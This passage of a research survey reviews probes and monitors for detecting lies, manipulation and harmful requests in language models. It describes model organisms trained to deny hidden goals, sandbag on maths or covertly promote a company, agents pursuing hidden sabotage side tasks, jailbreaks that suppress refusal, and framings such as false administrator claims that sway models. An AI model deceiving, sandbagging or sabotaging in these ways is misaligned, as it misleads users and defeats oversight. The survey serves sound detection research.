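Cooney and colleagues responded by training 13 *model organisms*, models given a deliberate fault for researchers to study. Some act as if the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. The translation contradicts the denial and suggests that the model has learned more than an automatic response. In the organisms built on the newer of two Qwen models, the gender they were trained to assume affected 78% of responses to new questions where gender was relevant.

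The researchers also discarded responses in which the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They then tested several detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
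|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fall in accuracy makes the two probes look worse than they are. Their AUROCs of 0.75 are still well above chance, but the threshold was set using ordinary responses and suited this material poorly.

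Training doesn't explain all of the fall. The 2025 method did no better than chance when Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, so it seems to fail on this kind of concealment however the model comes to do it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same test, so training probably did cause its drop.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this result partly reflects how the researchers chose their examples, since they had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a lie-detection method that already works, so the test may leave out the lies they most want to catch.

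### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from October 2026, avoid part of the labelling problem by leaving out intention. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, responses that assert at least one statement s for which

Bel(¬s | C)

holds. This means that the model believes s is false, given the context C. The failed lie counts as a knowing falsehood even though it is true, and the honest mistake doesn't count.

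They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, the model may state it when it has no reason to say otherwise, or its training may have required it to learn the fact. The labels in the training data rely mainly on the first kind, because such labels don't depend on which model is reading the text.

The dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 families of material, and half of them end in a knowing falsehood. Many were made by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. After an honest answer, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, and after a deceptive answer the reverse is true. FIBS includes all four combinations, so neither the final word nor the honesty of the earlier answer is enough to predict the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.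 The material is artificial, and only 5.5% of conversations include written reasoning.

They trained four kinds of probe. One averages linear probes from different layers, and another does the same with small neural networks. The third, called EFC, also uses patterns across tokens, and the fourth, the *axial* probe, is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers together. The extra power of the last two matters little for monitoring but makes them weaker evidence about what the model represents. But on most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other in the first sabotage test, so simple linear probes could read much of the information.

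An agent can commit sabotage without saying anything, so the researchers added questions that could be answered truthfully or falsely. They gave an agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the hidden states once with "No" as the answer and once with "Yes", then subtracted the "Yes" score from the "No" score. If the agent has begun the side task, "No" is the false answer and should score higher.

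| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text-based monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 sabotage scenarios | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 628 main tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text-based monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Some leading commercial models did worse than open ones because their providers blocked requests, so the comparison may understate what such monitors can do. The probes had a larger advantage when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen model tested, the EFC probe's detection rate for steps taken after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. The researchers set the alarm thresholds using the test data, but thresholds in real use would have to come from elsewhere.

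These results provide little evidence about an intention to mislead. The researchers supplied the agent's answer, "No", so the agent didn't choose it. The probe seems to detect whether an answer fits the information the model has from the conversation, which is closer to belief than to intention.

### Lies that the conversation doesn't reveal

A probe trained on FIBS might detect only contradictions within a conversation. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They removed the written reasoning and compared denials of a goal the model had with denials of goals it didn't have. The axial probe had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. In one comparison, one organism falsely denied a goal and another truthfully denied the same goal, and the AUROC was 0.995, although no monitor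 could tell these denials apart from the visible text.

These scores are well above those of the earlier probes, although the two studies selected their examples differently. However, a much simpler method did just as well by comparing the probabilities the model gives to an answer that admits lying and one that denies it. Its median AUROC across the organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The model's output probabilities therefore contained about as much information as the probe found inside the model. The false denials also concern subjects that each model was trained on, so both methods could be responding partly to familiarity.

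The probe did worst on an organism trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. This is surprising, because Cooney and colleagues had found unusually strong evidence of its hidden behaviour. When answering new questions, the mathematics organisms mentioned deliberate underperformance in their reasoning 94% of the time on average. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it directly. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

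Another model organism steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe easily detected its false denials to business customers, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the instructions said that the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model has a different "persona" for free users, which may not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs.

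Both explanations are plausible, and the researchers support the first with other tests. But it is hard to show that the probe has failed if a missed denial can always mean that the model had no such belief at the time. Researchers who look for knowing falsehoods don't have to label intentions, but they still have the problem of labelling beliefs.

### Misleading people with the truth

The analyst who lets the client assume that the auditors have approved the report has said nothing false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. Natarajan and colleagues trained some of their probes on instructions to conceal things or tell partial truths, which is closer to the analyst's case. Concealment instructions worked particularly well for sandbagging, but even the best targeted probe had an AUROC of only 0.657. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) treats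 fabrication and omission separately, and reports that a way to detect deception isn't necessarily a way to control it.

A monitor could adapt the inserted questions in FIBS. If a model told a client "The report is finished", the monitor could insert "Have the auditors approved it?" and score both possible answers. If the model represents that they haven't, "Yes" should look like a falsehood. This could reveal that the model had information it left out, but it wouldn't show that the model intended the client to draw the wrong conclusion. Someone would also have to think of the right question.

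### Whether a model asserts anything

So far, "lie" has meant that a model's output conflicts with something like a belief. A lie in the ordinary sense is also a speech act, and philosophers disagree about whether models perform speech acts. Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*. Chatbots have the function of giving information, switch between apparent statements, questions, warnings and stories, and defend what they have said and withdraw it when corrected. But it is doubtful whether they fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of other minds, or are subject to the norms of assertion.

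Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The child has some of the abilities that assertion requires and partly has others, so they call the answer *proto-assertion*, and they apply the term to chatbots too. Part of their evidence comes from inside models. They cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which shifting a model's hidden states along a direction for truth made the model treat false statements as true. Interventions like this are important because they provide evidence other than a probe's accuracy. If that accuracy were the only evidence that models have beliefs, researchers couldn't then use those beliefs to check the probe.

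Reto Gubelmann, one of the philosophers Williams and Bayne answer, denies that models perform speech acts. He argues that speaking is a kind of action and that models can't act because they lack intentions and have no interests of their own. Williams and Bayne illustrate the worry with ants that happen to spell out a true sentence in the sand, much like Searle's hieroglyphs made by water erosion. An agent that pursues a side task over many steps is harder to compare to the ants, but its goal still came from someone's instructions. The disagreement is then about whether a goal people gave a system can count as its own, which no probe could settle.

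*Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes Gubelmann's view that meaning depends on the norms of a community of speakers, and that these norms leave traces in text that models could learn from. A model could therefore recognise people's speech acts even if it performs none itself.

Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can assert only if the people it talks to can sanction it. Their example, as Williams and Bayne describe it, is a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, so the complaints aren't sanctions. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models can't learn causal relations and therefore can't understand other minds. The claim about causal relations is hard to defend for agents that complete long programming tasks, because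 they have to work out what their changes will do.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) treat a system's outputs as illocutionary acts and the resulting harms as perlocutionary effects. For example, they classify a sentence denying that bisexuality is real as an act of "erasing", whose effect is to reinforce a social hierarchy. Annotators can apply such a label without deciding whether the system intended anything.

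### What a detector needs to assume

Classifying outputs by function is enough for many purposes. For example, a company can compare its chatbot's output with its records to check whether the chatbot presented something false as a fact. If a detector is used on messages from people, there is no question about whether the writers perform speech acts, because people do.

Detecting knowing falsehoods also requires the model to have states that are enough like beliefs, and stable enough, to compare with its output. The model needn't be capable of assertion in the full sense. The FIBS probes work on a "No" that researchers inserted, even though nobody asserted it.

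Whether a probe can detect an intention to mislead depends on whether models have such intentions. If Gubelmann is right, they don't, and a probe that seems to detect one must be detecting something else, perhaps the deceptive character that the model is playing. Such a probe might still predict harmful behaviour well enough to be useful, but a positive result wouldn't show that the model had meant to deceive anyone.

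The answer also affects who is to blame. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating a chatbot as speaking on someone else's behalf doesn't always identify a responsible person, so either the chatbot isn't speaking at all or people need a broader idea of responsibility that could include it. A customer who loses money because a chatbot denied a fault has been misled in both cases, but if the chatbot wasn't speaking and nobody at the company knew about the fault, nobody has lied.

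## Manipulation and hidden purposes

A seller who tells a hesitant buyer "Two other people are viewing the flat this afternoon" may be passing on useful news or inventing rivals to rush the buyer. Either way, the seller is making an assertion. Someone who calls the second case manipulative is describing what the seller wants the assertion to achieve, not naming a second act. If that is right, manipulation has no illocutionary force of its own for a probe to detect.

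### Why manipulation isn't a force

Strawson requires the intentions behind an act to be open, which excludes most manipulation. His comparison of warning with showing off helps to explain why. A warning is more likely to put people on their guard if they realise that the speaker intends it to, but they will probably be less impressed by a speaker if they realise that he wants to impress them.

He also separates the response a speaker openly seeks from any further effects the speaker hopes that response will have. Suppose a host tells a guest that the last train leaves at eleven, hoping that the guest will go home. The act of informing is complete once the guest understands that the host is telling them when the train leaves. The host spoke because they wanted the guest to leave, but that wish isn't part of the utterance's force. A manipulator's purpose is usually a further aim of this kind.

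Maillat and Oswald (2009), in *Defining Manipulative Discourse*, point out that "Let me persuade you to come to the cinema with me" sounds natural, but becomes very odd if "manipulate" replaces "persuade". Neither verb passes Austin's test, since saying "I persuade you" or "I manipulate you" doesn't persuade or manipulate anyone. But as the cinema example illustrates, a persuader can announce the aim and still succeed, whereas a manipulator usually can't.

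*A theory of manipulative speech* (D'Ambrosio, 2026) defines such speech as "covertly strategic", meaning that the speaker pursues their own goals against the audience's interests while taking care to appear cooperative. On this view, manipulation depends on ordinary force, because a seller's manipulative remark works only if it passes for a helpful assertion. The condition that manipulation goes against the audience's interests is more doubtful. Maillat and Oswald describe someone who gets a seriously ill friend with a needle phobia to go to hospital by not mentioning that the treatment is an injection. They count this as manipulation even though it is meant to help the friend.

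### Flattery, guilt and false urgency

| Tactic | What the speaker says | Force | What the speaker hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery before a favour | "Your talk was the best of the day. Could you read my draft tonight?" | Compliment, then request | The compliment is there to make refusing awkward |
| Guilt trip | "Go and enjoy yourself. I'll be fine on my own." | Permission, then assertion | The speaker wants the hearer to feel too guilty to go |
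| False urgency | "The price goes up at midnight." | Assertion | The deadline is invented |

Only the last of these has to involve a false statement. A detector for statements the speaker knows to be false might catch it, but the seller could get the same effect by actually raising the price at midnight. The flatterer may sincerely admire the talk, and openly wants the colleague to recognise the request. So neither force nor sincerity distinguishes flattery from praise that happens to come before a request.

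The difference is whether the speaker would have praised the talk if they hadn't wanted a favour. A single message can't settle that, but a series of messages might help. Suppose someone compliments the recipient in eight of every ten emails that ask for something and in one of every ten that don't. That pattern is some evidence that the compliments serve the requests, though many people think it rude to open with a request. For the midnight deadline, the best evidence is the next day's price, which is outside the conversation.

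### Manipulation in the open

One objection to linking manipulation with secrecy is that some manipulators hide nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, where the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. The entry also describes several defenses of the link. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that the influence itself is hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that the manipulator's real intentions are hidden, and Gregory Whitfield holds that the manipulator only needs to be able to deny them. None of these defenses fits nagging very well.

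In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses two harder cases from other philosophers. In Anne Barnhill's, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, and keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In Moti Gorin's, Adams wants a promotion and tries to make Wilson, a rival and recovering alcoholic, start drinking again. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why. Klenk concludes that manipulators are always careless in how they influence people but only sometimes secretive.

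One reply is that Mike is open about the outcome he wants but not about his method. If he had added "I'm telling you this to make you feel guilty", Janice might have gone to New York out of annoyance. This reply is plausible for many guilt trips, but Adams hides neither the aim nor the method, so manipulation isn't always covert.

It still isn't a force, because Strawson's account also requires the hearer to respond partly because they recognize the intention. The parent gives in because they are tired of hearing about the phone. Each sentence of the nagging is an ordinary request, and the pressure comes from how many there are. Wilson drinks because there is alcohol in front of her during a bad week, and she would be just as tempted if she had no idea what Adams intended.

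Some tactics that people call manipulative do have a force of their own. "Fine, but don't expect me to talk to you this weekend" is a mild threat. Insinuation may be another case. *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* argues, against Strawson, that a speaker who insinuates something intends the hearer to recognise that intention. If so, a model could in principle detect some manipulation by recognising the act. To detect other manipulation, it would need evidence about how several acts fit together and what they are for.

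### Probes for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes to track persuasion through whole conversations. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each label. The researchers ran them through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and trained probes on hidden states from a late layer. One probe detected whether the persuasion had succeeded, and another whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Five more estimated personality traits of the person being persuaded, such as agreeableness and extraversion.

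They also tested the probes after each turn of the conversations in two other collections. GPT models wrote the DailyPersuasion conversations, which have about 10 turns. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to get another to donate to charity, usually over about 20 turns.

On DailyPersuasion, the success probe had a perfect AUROC at the second-last turn but did poorly on most earlier turns. On the human conversations, it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would donate, and then got worse. It seems to have responded to friendliness as well as agreement, which would explain the decline. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its score fell sharply when the person refused, but rose again when the two wished each other a nice day.

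Asking Llama directly gave peaks at nearly the same turns, so the probe's main advantage for this task was speed. A probe adds almost no computation if a model is already processing the conversation.

The probe also appeared to be more accurate on strategy. GPT-4's strategy labels agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.33), so Jaipersaud and colleagues had no reliable answers to test against. Instead, they compared each method's average mix of strategies at each turn with the mix in GPT-4.1-Nano's labels. The probe's mix was closer than that of Llama's own answers at most turns, but averages can match even when many of the individual judgements differ. The probe was also trained on conversations generated by a related OpenAI model, which may have helped it match GPT-4.1-Nano. On personality, no method was consistently best.

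The success probe detects a perlocutionary effect mainly from the target's replies, so it is most reliable once the target has said yes or no, which is too late for a warning. The charity fundraisers were also open about their aim, so these results don't show whether a probe could distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A fairer test would compare two fundraising conversations that are identical except for an opening that shows one fundraiser planning to keep the money.

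### What annotators call manipulation

Training a probe for manipulation itself requires labels. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collects 4,000 short dialogues from film scripts and defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This definition seems to include an honest sales pitch and exclude the friend who conceals the injection, so annotators had to rely partly on their own idea of manipulation.

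Three students labelled each of the 4,000 dialogues, with a kappa of 0.596. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues and split two to one on the rest, so any two annotators agreed about 82% of the time. Kappa is lower because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when around 70% of the dialogues are labelled "manipulative". Manipulation is much rarer in ordinary talk, but the researchers had used 175 stock phrases and a trained classifier to find dialogues likely to be manipulative.

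To build that classifier, Wang and colleagues first asked GPT-4 Turbo to find manipulative dialogues, but they agreed with only 464 of the 1,378 it flagged. Joy and anger were the most common emotions in both manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues, so tone would not have been a good guide either. They also plotted embeddings of the dialogues and found the two kinds mixed together, though a linear probe might still separate them.

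One drawback of using film dialogue to study covert aims is that screenwriters usually want the audience to notice manipulation that the victim misses. The annotators are in the audience's position, but real manipulators have no reason to make their aims so clear to an onlooker.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used conversations among several people, each labelled by five students, and reports a kappa of 0.429. The students found shaming and anger fairly straightforward but had trouble with accusations, denials and feigned innocence. One would expect this if purpose and background facts matter. For example, "I never said that" is manipulative if the speaker did say it and wants the hearer to doubt their own memory, but otherwise it is just a denial.

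Training annotators can make their labels more consistent without making them more accurate. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) required candidates to score at least 85% on 100 dialogues from MentalManip before they could start annotating. The earlier annotators had labelled these dialogues unanimously, so the test selected people who shared their idea of manipulation.

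### When the hearer is a model

People also use flattery, urgency and claims of authority on chatbots. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such framing works on five open models. The researchers put two harmless but contradictory instructions in one message, such as one to argue that remote work improves productivity and another to argue that it reduces productivity. With no framing, the models tried to follow both in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then added a short framing before the second instruction and counted how often the models followed only that instruction.

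| Strategy | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | "I've been patient and understanding with you." | Among the strongest |
| Claimed status | "As your system administrator, I'm adjusting the settings for this request." | Among the strongest |
| Direct override | "Make this the sole focus right now" | Among the strongest |
| Social proof | "Most AI assistants I've tested have been able to do this task." | Among the weakest |
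| Hypothetical | "In a theoretical framework, how would you approach" | Among the weakest |

They wrote 400 of these framings, covering 13 strategies and averaging eight words. Of the five models, Mistral-7B had the lowest rate of following only the framed instruction, at 27%, and one of the two Qwen models had the highest, at 64%. Part of this effect came from simply adding text, since the Qwen models followed the second instruction 42% of the time when nonsense came before it. Meaningful framing raised the rate above its level with nonsense in all five models, a relative increase of 43% to 233%. The ten most effective framings worked 74% to 85% of the time, and the ten least effective worked less than 11% of the time.

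The five models also ranked the strategies in much the same order, with a concordance of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training, though a few choices of wording could have affected all five models in the same way. The reciprocity framing includes the words "Please help me now with", while the hypothetical framing asks how the model would approach the task, so a model might be responding to how the request is worded rather than to the social pressure. The nonsense text doesn't control for this, but a plain "Please help me now with" would.

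The strong strategies also differ in the information they give the model. A user who writes "Make this the sole focus right now" is specifying which instruction to follow, so a model that follows it has simply understood the user. A true claim to be an administrator changes the force of the request, because a request from someone with authority over the hearer can be an order. An appeal to reciprocity cites the user's past patience, which is no reason to prefer one instruction to the other, so its effect looks most like that of flattery on a person.

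Geng and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, and they left out threats. Their experiment also can't separate manipulation from honest context, because a user in a real crisis and a user inventing one can send the same words. A model can't respond differently to the two users unless something else in the conversation reveals the lie.

### Harmful requests and refusal

The same limit applies to requests that hide a harmful purpose. "What time does the night guard leave?" could come from a worried tenant or a burglar. Research on harmful requests mostly concerns an easier problem, in which the harm is visible in what the user asks for, so the problem is more about propositional content than hidden purpose.

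Much of this work uses a *refusal direction*. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes the standard way to compute it. Researchers average the hidden states at the last token of several hundred harmful prompts, do the same for several hundred harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. Steering along this direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. But the direction could represent the harmfulness of the prompt, or only the refusal that the model is about to write.

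Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to tell harmfulness and refusal apart by looking at requests the model had handled wrongly. They compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model had accepted were closest to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closest to accepted harmless requests by the end of the prompt.

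The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. Steering with it made models refuse harmless requests, as the refusal direction did. They also added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

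The first of these results is strong evidence, because a direction that produces a refusal in one setting and "Certainly" in the other can't just be promoting words of refusal. The second is weaker, because promoting those words would also promote "No", which could hide a change in the model's judgement.

The separation also helps explain some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to flag unsafe content. Persuasive framing can apparently stop a model from refusing even when the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) uses this finding to train models whose harmfulness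 and refusal directions are more closely coupled.

An informal experiment from 2026 led to a very different conclusion, that the refusal direction reflects grammar rather than danger. The experimenter wrote 20 sets of four sentences, each with an instruction and a description in harmful and harmless versions. One harmful instruction was "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", and its harmless version replaced "bomb" with "candle". Across nine models, whether a sentence was an instruction or a description explained far more of the variation along the direction than whether it was harmful (partial eta squared of 0.64 against 0.08, where the measure is the share a factor explains after setting aside the other factors). In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher along the direction than the harmful one. The candle tutorial, for example, scored higher than the bomb tutorial. The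 experimenter's explanation is that the direction measures how much a text resembles a typical instruction, and that rare words like "ransomware" make it less typical.

However, the experimenter computed this refusal direction from pairs of stock replies such as "I can't" and "Of course", so the result doesn't show what the standard direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, would track.

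The experimenter also built a second direction from pairs of instructions like the bomb and the candle, so that grammar couldn't account for the differences within a pair. This direction still varied mostly with grammar (0.61 against 0.006), which the experimenter took as a sign that models may not encode harmfulness linearly. But the experimenter used principal component analysis of the differences, which normally begins by subtracting their average. The average difference is what the harmful instructions have in common, so if the experimenter used the normal version, this step removed the harmfulness signal before the direction was computed.

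It also makes sense for a refusal direction to distinguish instructions from descriptions, because someone who writes that bombs are explosive devices hasn't asked for anything that could be refused. The difference the experimenter attributes to grammar could therefore be a difference in force, and the 20 sets can't separate the two because every request in them is an imperative. Adding "I need a tutorial on how to make a candle" would help separate them, since it is a request but not an imperative. The direction follows requests if it groups that sentence with the instructions, and grammar if it groups it with the descriptions. Testing the harmfulness direction from Zhao and colleagues on the same sentences would show whether it still separates bombs from candles when nobody is asking for either.

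## Using force to detect harmful speech

Suppose a blackmailer writes "Pay by Friday or I'll publish the photos", and the victim copies the sentence into a message to a helpline. A detector that looks for threatening words would flag both messages. One that recognised force could treat the first as a threat and the second as a report or a request for help. It would also have to work out who is threatening whom, because the victim's message contains a threat made by someone else.

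### Speakers and addressees

| Where the sentence appears | What the sender is doing | Who threatens whom | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the victim | Threatening | The blackmailer threatens the victim | Block it or alert a moderator |
| The victim's message to a helpline | Reporting, and probably asking for help | The blackmailer threatened the victim earlier | Help the victim |
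| A novel | Telling a story | One character threatens another | None |
| A request for a chatbot to draft the letter | Requesting | Nobody yet, but the user would threaten someone by sending it | Decline to write it |
| An email that a chatbot's search tool returns | The tool only passes the text on | The email's author threatens the user | Tell the user |

The label "contains a threat" fits every row, but the right response differs. To tell the rows apart, a detector would need a version of Searle's F(p) that names the speaker and the addressee and allows one act to contain another. The victim's message would then be

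report(victim → helpline, threat(blackmailer → victim, publish the photos))

and the user's message to the chatbot would be

request(user → chatbot, draft a letter for threat(user → recipient, publish the photos))

A detector that found only the outer act would classify the second message as a request, like nearly everything else people type to chatbots, and miss what the letter is for. If it found only the inner act, it would treat the victim as a blackmailer. Recognising force alone is therefore more useful for screening messages between people than for screening requests to a chatbot.

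Some of this information is available without any probe. A platform knows which account sent a message and who received it, and a chatbot's developer knows which text came from a tool. These records are more reliable than the model's hidden states. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of whether text came from the user, a tool or itself can be wrong. But the records can't show that the sender of a message is quoting someone else.

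### Quoted and reported harm

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. The blackmailer uses the sentence about the photos, while the victim mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that software that misses this difference can suppress people who quote hateful or false claims to counter them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a related mistake in newer language models. One rule covered only text that gave practical instructions for something harmful, but models also blocked requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures.

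Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested how a commercial detector handles messages from different speakers. The detector screens text for harms such as fraud, romance scams and bullying. Language models wrote 2,332 test messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages.

| Message | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From a perpetrator | 814 | 95.1% |
| From a victim of ongoing harm | 258 | 89.9% |
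| From a third party reporting ongoing harm | 107 | 63.6% |
| From a victim describing harm that is over | 126 | 0% |
| Educational or protective text | 133 | 0% |

The detector seems to do more than match words, since it flagged most victims of ongoing harm but none whose trouble was over. But the models that wrote the messages may have made that difference unusually clear. The detector caught only 19 of 28 harmful messages in a small set written by a different model family, so it may also do worse on messages from real people. A firm hired by the detector's vendor paid for the study.

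Tuzhykov counts flagging a current victim's message as a success because a moderator should see it. But a platform that automatically blocked every flagged message would silence nine in ten of these victims. The detector returns the type of harm, a risk score and a recommended action, but a platform would also need to know who is harming whom. The low flag rate for third parties matters to any platform that relies on bystanders to report harm, although the vendor offers special settings for such reports, which the study didn't test.

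### Threats in fiction

Nobody seems to have published a test of a probe on the same threat when it is made, quoted and narrated. The closest experiments on fiction concern false statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They tested eight existing probes for truth or deception on 8,916 responses, comparing the characters' false answers with accurate ones.

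Many of the probes failed to separate the two, especially when both answers followed the same instruction to play the character. Further tests showed that many were tracking something else, such as whether an answer followed the instructions or was likely in context, both of which are true of a false answer from a model playing a flat-earther.

A character's line is arguably not an assertion by the model, so a probe may be right not to flag it as a lie. But a probe that doesn't flag the line because it complies with an instruction would also miss a real lie that someone had instructed the model to tell. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested had the opposite fault and flagged harmless fiction. Neither result suggests that the probes detect who is asserting what. Training data can help, however. Von Klinski and colleagues got the best overall results from a new linear probe whose training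 examples included answers that conflicted with the instructions.

Other work suggests that models do represent whose voice they are writing in. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare ordinary replies from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with its replies in character (as a janitor, teacher, robot or dog) and with stories it wrote. After they removed features that were rare, common to every setting or tied to the wording of the prompt, 225 remained in a middle layer. Ordinary replies shared 44 features with role-play but only 7 with stories.

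This could help a detector distinguish a chatbot that threatens its user from one that writes a threatening villain. But the prompts for stories also asked for a different kind of text, and more than half of the features found only in stories related to starting a story. The separation was also imperfect, because the model sometimes entered the state typical of role-play without being asked when users expressed strong emotion. A detector that discounted everything written in that state might miss a threat to a distressed user.

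In a novel, a detector also has to assign each threat to the right character. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) found that accuracy depends heavily on how well a model's representations separate the true speaker from other characters mentioned nearby. Attribution may not matter to a moderator checking a novel, but it does when a victim forwards a conversation among several people.

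Games cause similar problems. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes users asking for tips on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Most of the probes in the comparison relied on alarming keywords, so they flagged these requests as harmful.

### Requests with the same subject and force

A user might ask a chatbot to draft a blackmail letter or to explain why such a letter is illegal. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of requests like these, one harmful and one legitimate, with the same subject and similar wording. Schwarz trained a probe for each of five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones.

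| | Broad collections | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. This is possible because the subject also affects the score. Suppose two requests about malware score 9 (harmful) and 8 (harmless), and two about blackmail score 7 (harmful) and 6 (harmless). The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful blackmail request also flags the harmless malware request.

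Classifiers that used only words or strings of letters fell further, to AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. Probes trained on matched pairs reached 0.98 or more, which shows that the hidden states contained the distinction. But a classifier using only words reached 0.955 after the same training, and the probes' predictions added nothing measurable to those of text-based classifiers. The harmful and harmless requests evidently still differed in wording.

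Both members of each pair are requests, so only their content can distinguish them, and some differences aren't in the message. Schwarz gives the example of malware, which someone might be analysing for an authorised investigation or adapting for an attack. The user can claim authorisation in either case, and the message can't show whether the claim is true.

### When threats are rare

Suppose 100 messages in a million are coercive, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

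A platform can send flagged messages to a second, more careful check. The table shows how much the results depend on how many false alarms this check confirms, assuming it also confirms 90% of the true alarms.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check confirms 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second check confirms 20% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

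The last row may be closer to what happens if both stages rely on similar cues. The first stage has already filtered out the easy messages, and those left are likely to include quotations, jokes, fiction and victims' reports. If the second stage also responds to threatening words, it will wrongly confirm many of these. For at least half of the final alarms to be right, the second stage can confirm at most 81 of the first stage's 9,999 false alarms.

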